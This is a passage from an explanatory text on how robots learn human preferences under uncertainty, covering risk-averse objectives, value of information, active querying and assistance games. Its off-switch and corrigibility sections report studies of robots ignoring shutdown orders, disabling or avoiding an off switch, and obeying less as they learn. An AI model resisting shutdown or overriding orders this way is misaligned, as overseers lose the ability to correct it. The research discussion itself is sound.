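The maximum entropy method left the weight for mud at its starting value of zero because the demonstrations contained no mud. It gave grass a weight of −0.304, so the vehicle preferred mud to grass.

The cautious rule contributed less to this result than its name suggests. Ellis and colleagues set the threshold at 0.99, and the entropy for mud was 0.981 with the uniform prior and 0.797 with the informed one. Both values were below the threshold, so the vehicle used the mean weight. It avoided mud because that mean was low, largely as a result of the prior. The average of the four permitted weights is −0.5, so any unseen terrain starts out with a penalty. This is good evidence that a sensible prior is better than an accidental zero, but it is little evidence about risk aversion.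 With a threshold of 0.95 and the uniform prior, the rule would have applied and given both mud and grass the lowest weight, −2.

### Trading the average against the tail

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, let the designer choose how cautious the robot should be. Their method, BROIL, minimizes

λ × expected cost + (1 − λ) × CVaR.

At λ = 1 this is the expected-cost rule, and at λ = 0 the robot considers only the tail. One reason to prefer CVaR to value at risk is that finding the best policy for value at risk is NP-hard. When the environment has a finite number of states and known dynamics, the formula with σ turns the CVaR problem into a linear program. A personal computer solved problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the method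 to continuous states and unknown dynamics.

In one test, a robot chose whether to replace a factory machine's parts or leave them to age. Replacing them is expensive. Leaving them is cheap on average but has a small chance of being very expensive, and this risk grows as the machine ages. At λ = 1 the robot never replaced anything. At λ = 0, with a tail of 1 per cent, it sometimes replaced parts in the second and third stages of ageing and always did so in the fourth. At intermediate values of λ, a small increase in expected cost came with a large improvement in the tail.

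The second test shows the effect of the zero point. A demonstrator crossed a grid on white squares and avoided red ones, but never visited a corner from which the shortest way out led through red. Brown and colleagues compared two objectives for BROIL, using 2,000 samples from the same posterior and a 5 per cent tail for both. When BROIL minimized the tail of the robot's own cost, the robot took a short cut through a red square, because white squares might be costly too and the long way round used more of them. When it minimized the tail of the robot's cost relative to the demonstrator's, the robot avoided red completely. The demonstrator had used only white squares, so a high cost for white would have raised both their costs, and the remaining risk came from red.

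Measuring costs against the demonstrator is appealing because it ties the robot's performance to something the person actually did. At the laptop, the observed features were (2.0, 0.3). With w between 0.598 and 0.760, the worst-case rule relative to those features gives a clearance of 1.425. At that clearance, the robot exceeds the demonstration by 0.031 in both features, so the comparison doesn't depend on w.

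Kamoutsi, Banjac and Lygeros (2021), in *Efficient Performance Bounds for Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations*, use this rule without a posterior, allowing all non-negative weights that sum to one. The worst weights then put everything on a single feature, so the robot minimizes its largest excess over the demonstrator in any one feature. For the laptop this also gives 1.425. The robot is again matching features, as Abbeel and Ng's did. Kamoutsi and colleagues prove that, whatever the person's weights are, the cost of their policy is with high probability at most slightly higher than the demonstrator's. This difference in cost shrinks with the square root of the number of demonstrations and of the number of steps the algorithm takes, apart from an approximation error.

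A correct posterior can provide a tighter bound. Brown and colleagues cite their earlier work on bounding the value at risk of a given policy. In the laptop example, if the robot passes at 1.358, the posterior probability that its regret is below 0.10 is 95 per cent.

BROIL had better average and tail performance than a maximum entropy method and an older worst-case method. But Brown and colleagues measured performance across samples from the same posterior that BROIL had optimized for, so the results depend on the posterior being right. They say that the method does not guarantee safety.

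Someone also has to choose λ and the size of the tail, and the person's demonstrations may already reflect some caution. Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, simulated users who compared robot movements among pedestrians and gave extra weight to rare collisions. A learner that assumed the users averaged over outcomes had persistently higher regret than one that modelled their attitude to risk, apparently because it distorted the reward weights to account for their caution. A robot that learned these distorted weights and then applied CVaR could count the same caution twice.

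### A posterior that is confident and wrong

These rules respond only to uncertainty that the posterior contains, so they give no reliable protection when it is confidently wrong.

Take the person who misjudges the laptop's position by 0.3. After 100 demonstrations the robot believes that w is 0.894, with a standard deviation of 0.025, when the true value is 0.75 and the person wants a clearance of 1.5:

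| Rule | Clearance | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost or minimax regret | 1.788 | 0.083 |
| Worst-case cost, one standard deviation | 1.738 | 0.057 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 1.685 | 0.034 |

With the first rule, the posterior gives a 95 per cent probability that the regret is below 0.01, but the actual regret is more than 0.08.

The cautious rules do better here, but only because they happen to move the robot in the right direction. If the person had misjudged the position by 0.3 in the other direction, the robot would estimate w at about 0.6. The expected-cost rule would then pass at 1.20 with a regret of 0.09, and the worst-case rule would pass at 1.15 with a regret of 0.12.

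The robot could guard against this by distrusting its posterior and allowing every w from 0 to 1. Worst-case cost and minimax regret then both give a clearance of 1, where the two features are equal and the cost is 1 whatever w is. This protects the robot from any mistake about w, but it ignores every demonstration. It also doesn't help the person who passes at a clearance of 3 to keep coffee off their clothes, because no w between 0 and 1 makes a clearance above 2 the best choice. None of these rules will choose such a clearance, however cautious the designer makes them.

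## Asking, deferring and seeking more demonstrations

Even under the expected-cost rule, uncertainty about w matters once the robot can learn something before it acts. After one demonstration at the laptop, its belief about w is centred on 0.679 with a standard deviation of 0.081, so passing at 1.358 has an expected regret of 4 Var(w), or about 0.026. With a standard deviation of 0.01, the expected regret would be 0.0004, and the robot would have almost nothing to gain from asking.

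The *value of information* is the amount by which an observation y is expected to lower the cost of the robot's best choice:

min over x of E[C(x)] − E over y of { min over x of E[C(x) | y] }.

The first term is the expected cost of acting now. The second is the expected cost if the robot sees y before it chooses. The difference is never negative, because the robot could ignore y and do what it would have done without it.

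A second demonstration with the same noise adds about 144 to the precision of 153, which lowers the expected regret for one trip by about 0.013, to about 0.013. The robot should request it only if it costs the person less than that reduction. A third would lower the regret by only another 0.004. If each demonstration costs the person 0.1, the robot should request no more for a single trip, but four more for 100 trips.

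Resolving uncertainty has no value if it cannot change the robot's choice. Suppose furniture leaves only the two routes past the laptop, and the robot believes that w is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1. At the first table, the wide route is best for all these weights, so learning w would not help. At the second table, where the wide route has a detour of 12, both routes have an expected cost of 3. Knowing w would reduce the expected cost to 2, so the information is worth 1. One demonstration there by a person who never errs provides all of that value, because it shows whether w is above or below 0.75, and so which route is better.

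The robot calculates all this from its own posterior. After 100 demonstrations by the person who misjudges the laptop's position, it calculates that even being told w would reduce its regret by only 0.0025, but its actual regret is 0.083.

### Choosing where to ask

The active version of Losey and O'Malley's filter picks the environment expected to shrink its covariance matrix most, where the matrix's size is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The robot might change the environment by starting from a different position or showing the person a virtual scene.

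This rule favours environments where H is large, meaning that small changes in the weights change the optimal features a lot. When w is about 0.68, H is (9.4, −4.5) at the cluttered table and (5.4, −2.6) at the ordinary one. If the feature errors are equally large at both tables, a demonstration at the cluttered table gives three times as much Fisher information as one at the ordinary table. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 2, it gives only about 1.75 times as much.

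In Losey and O'Malley's simulations, the robot learned nothing about the laptop's weight when its path was far from the laptop, because local corrections didn't change the laptop feature. The robot chose to start between the laptop and the table when it was equally unsure about their weights, and nearer the table when it was less sure about the table's. This rule for choosing a start reduces uncertainty about the weights whether or not they affect later decisions, so its choices can differ from those that maximize the value of information.

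### Choosing what to ask

A robot can also show the person two trajectories and ask which they prefer. The usual model of the answer is the Boltzmann model with only two options. A common way to choose the pair is to maximize the *mutual information* between the answer and the weights:

I = H(answer) − E over w of H(answer | w),

where H now stands for entropy. The best question is one whose answer the robot can't predict but the person finds easy. With β = 2 and the belief above, three possible questions compare as follows:

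| Clearances shown | Chance of preferring the wider one | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 2.0 | 51% | 0.10 bits |
| 1.3 and 1.4 | 50% | 0.001 bits |
| 0 and 0.7 | 94% | 0.008 bits |

The second pair is too similar for the person to judge reliably, and the robot can already guess the answer to the third. A full demonstration under the same model would give 0.07 bits of information, less than the best of these questions gives. This fits Ghosal and colleagues' finding that comparisons are better than demonstrations when people are very noisy.

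Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, instead favour asking about trajectories whose predicted reward is both high and uncertain, which avoids questions about how to rank bad trajectories. Their method learned from fewer interactions on average than earlier methods in simulated manipulation tasks, though a program that knew the true reward, rather than a person, answered the questions.

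If someone paid little attention to a feature while demonstrating, the posterior may concentrate on the wrong weight for it, and the robot then uses its first questions to correct the error. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues correct the posterior before the robot asks anything. They keep the posterior for well-supervised features, make it flat for neglected ones, and concentrate it near zero for features that a language model labels irrelevant. They then choose questions by mutual information, which favours questions about the neglected features.

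Merker and colleagues tested this on a simulated seven-joint arm in two scenes, each with four relevant features and four distractors. The simulated person gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of the relevant features. They scored each method by the true reward of the 20 trajectories it ranked highest. Averaged over 20 combinations of scene and neglected features, the corrected belief beat the standard method by 13.0 per cent after five questions and 11.3 per cent after ten. Correcting only the irrelevant features helped less, which suggests much of the gain came from discarding misleading evidence.

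Twelve people then answered ten questions in each of two tasks, under four conditions. The robot used either the standard belief or the corrected one, and either did or didn't tell them which feature it was unsure about. The corrected belief and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for each), and together they helped more than the sum of their separate effects. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer, but participants did not significantly prefer having them. One participant wasn't sure how much to prioritize the named feature over the others. In simulations with one neglected feature, explanations helped at first but then reduced performance, because the answers no longer showed how to balance that feature against the rest.

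The researchers gave the robot the correct list of neglected features and assigned participants their preferences. The study is therefore good evidence that targeted questions help once the robot has identified the neglected features, but it doesn't test whether the robot can identify them.

### Letting the person decide

A robot can also announce what it plans to do and let the person stop it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) provides a general framework for such interactions, now usually called an *assistance game*. A human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the human knows the weights that determine it. The robot's fixed aim is to maximize reward under the human's weights, whatever they are. For example, a robot that learns that its user wants coffee should bring them some rather than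 start wanting coffee for itself.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that finding the best pair of strategies reduces to a single-agent planning problem with a hidden state. The robot's belief about the weights contains all the information it needs from the past.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies the framework to a single decision. The robot is considering an action but doesn't know its value to the person, U. It can act immediately, switch itself off for a value of zero, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the off switch. A rational person allows the action exactly when U is positive, so waiting gains the robot

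Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

This is the value of the information in the person's decision, so it cannot be negative. At the second table, let the action be going over the laptop, and let the wide route replace switching off. Then U = 12 − 16w, which is equally likely to be anywhere from −4 to 4, and Δ is 1, as before.

Real people make mistakes. Suppose U is 1 with probability p and −1 otherwise, and the person decides correctly with probability r. The three options are worth:

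- 2p − 1 for acting
- 0 for switching off
- pr − (1 − p)(1 − r) = p + r − 1 for waiting

The robot should wait when r is greater than both p and 1 − p, meaning that the person is more likely to be right than the robot's own best guess. The decision also depends on the stakes. If p = 0.9 but a good outcome is worth 1 and a bad one −9, acting is worth zero on average, and the robot should wait for anyone who is right more than half the time.

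Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a condition for a Gaussian belief about U, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If the person allows the action with the Boltzmann probability 1/(1 + exp(−βU)), it simplifies to

β > 2|μ|/σ².

For a positive μ, the reasoning is as follows:

1. The alternative to waiting is acting. Waiting loses U whenever the person stops the action, so the expected loss is E[U/(1 + exp(βU))].
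2. Under the Gaussian belief, a value u is exp(2μu/σ²) times as probable as −u.
3. If β = 2μ/σ², the two factors balance, so the person is as likely to stop an action worth u as one worth −u. The expected loss is then exactly zero.
4. With a higher β, the person stops fewer good actions and more bad ones, so waiting is better.

With μ = 1 and β = 2, the robot defers only when σ is above 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car is fairly sure what it should do and the toddler's judgement is poor, so it shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

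### When the incentive fails

The incentive to defer shrinks as the robot learns. With a perfectly rational person and μ = 1, waiting gains 0.083 when σ = 1, 0.004 when σ = 0.5 and about two millionths when σ = 0.25. Even a slight penalty for waiting would outweigh that last gain. Designers can't fix this by making the robot permanently unsure, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that excess uncertainty makes it less useful, especially when it has many possible actions. They also note that the robot in their game can learn only from the person's decision. A robot with another source of information might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

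A robot should defer less as it learns, if its model is right. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that infers a person's weights from a series of orders. They prove that if the robot has a correct model and prior and acts on its posterior mean, it does at least as well on average as one that follows every order. As it learns, it obeys less, until it follows only the optimal orders.

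The result doesn't hold when the robot's model is wrong. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots whose models lacked features obeyed less than they should have, and some did worse than a blindly obedient robot. The person who wants a clearance of 3 to protect their clothes could order it every day without effect, because no w in the robot's model makes that clearance optimal.

A wrong model of the person's errors can have a similar effect. Suppose the person who misjudged the laptop's position notices where it is and orders a clearance of 1.5. If the robot treats this order as one more demonstration after the previous 100, it lowers its planned clearance only from 1.788 to 1.785.

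In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) constructs a case where the robot ignores an order to shut down. A risky action is worth 2 or −50 to the person, with equal probability, and a safe one is worth 1. In 10 per cent of cases a programming error reverses a sign, so the robot calculates the risky action's value as 2 or 54. Both values are higher than those it gives to the safe action and to shutting down, so it takes the risky action whatever the person tells it. Robots with the error cause a loss of 50 in 5 per cent of all cases, which makes the average outcome negative whatever the person does.

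The case is artificial, but it shows the main problem with the favourable theorems, which is that they assume the robot's posterior is correct. People want an off switch mainly for when something in the robot is wrong. Carey argues that shutdown should depend on one small, verified component rather than on the whole prior and reward function.

In Carey's example, programming the robot to obey the switch makes the average outcome positive again, unless the robot can avoid situations where the person can press it. Rewarding the robot for shutting down doesn't reliably solve this. A large reward makes it shut down even when it is working properly. A reward equal to what it expects to lose by shutting down works if avoiding the switch leaves the robot slightly worse off, but fails if avoiding it leaves the robot slightly better off. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes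 separate reward functions in strict order of priority, so no amount of task reward can outweigh the safety rewards.

Milli and colleagues suggest making the robot err towards obedience by including too many features rather than too few, and by using maximum-likelihood weights, which in their setting lead to the same choices even if β is wrong. Such a robot should follow almost any first order, because some set of weights usually makes that order optimal. They therefore have the robot obey the first ten orders and check how many it would have followed if each had been the first. If the share is well below one, the robot is probably missing features and should keep obeying. This check improved results in their simulations when features were missing, but it wouldn't detect the misjudged laptop, because w = 0.9 fits a clearance of 1.8 perfectly.

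### Demonstrations meant to teach

So far the demonstrator has just done the task. A *literal* demonstrator does this as well as they can, while a *pedagogic* one chooses actions partly for what the robot will learn from them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an example to show that the second approach can be better for both the person and the robot. The person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ.

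Suppose θ = 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each item is worth 1, so a literal demonstrator makes two staples. The robot infers that the person prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 during the demonstration and gains 4.1 afterwards. Making one of each is better whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, but a literal demonstrator would do so only when θ is exactly 1/2.

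In simulated grids with 500 random reward functions, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared literal demonstrations with instructive ones, which were designed to match the features a robot would expect under the true weights. The instructive demonstrations gave significantly lower regret. A literal demonstrator went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while an instructive one also visited other good areas.

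The robot may not know which kind of demonstrator it has. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that it is safer to assume a literal one, and their experiments with human data support this. The reason is easiest to see when each player responds as well as possible to the other's assumed behaviour:

1. A pedagogic person chooses actions that work well with a literal robot, so the pair does at least as well as a literal person with a literal robot.
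2. A literal robot responds as well as possible to a literal person, so they do at least as well as a literal person with a robot that expects teaching.
3. Wrongly assuming a literal person is therefore no worse than wrongly assuming a pedagogic one.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, reply that a literal robot can be impossible to redirect. In their example, a person and a robot each add one block to a partly built structure. One target shape needs both blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. If the robot initially gives the first shape a probability of b, seeing the person place a block at the side raises that probability to at most 2b/(1 + b), however rational the robot thinks the person is. When b is below one third, the updated probability is still below one half, so the robot builds the second shape whatever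 the person does.

A robot that expects people to teach it assumes that someone who wanted the second shape would have placed their block on top to avoid confusion, so it treats a block at the side as a clear request for the first shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that this gives people more control even if the robot's model of them is inaccurate. But someone who wants the second shape and isn't thinking about the robot may well place their block at the side, and the robot would then build the wrong shape. The argument for more control is strongest for people who know how the robot interprets them, and Milli and Dragan's result matters more for everyone else. The block example is a calculation with two possible goals and no human participants.

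### Assistance games with many possible goals

Assistance games are hard to solve because the robot has to plan over everything it might come to believe. Earlier work used games with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, in which an assistant helps someone build a house in a version of Minecraft without seeing the plan for the house.

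A standard reinforcement learning method, PPO, learned to do almost nothing, because most blocks it placed while unsure of the plan were wrong. AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. A neural network predicts the rewards and the person's next actions, and a search procedure uses these predictions to plan. Laidlaw and colleagues tested both methods with a simulated builder on houses that neither had seen in training:

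| Assistant | House completed | Builder's actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The assistant also significantly reduced the number of actions that real players needed, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. It learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high and the player broke one block, it removed the rest of the extra blocks.

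This is good evidence that computation need not limit assistance games to toy problems. It is weaker evidence about deference under a wrong model. The training and test houses came from the same collection and the reward counted correct and incorrect blocks, so the assistant was right about the range of goals the player could have, even though it didn't know which house the player wanted.
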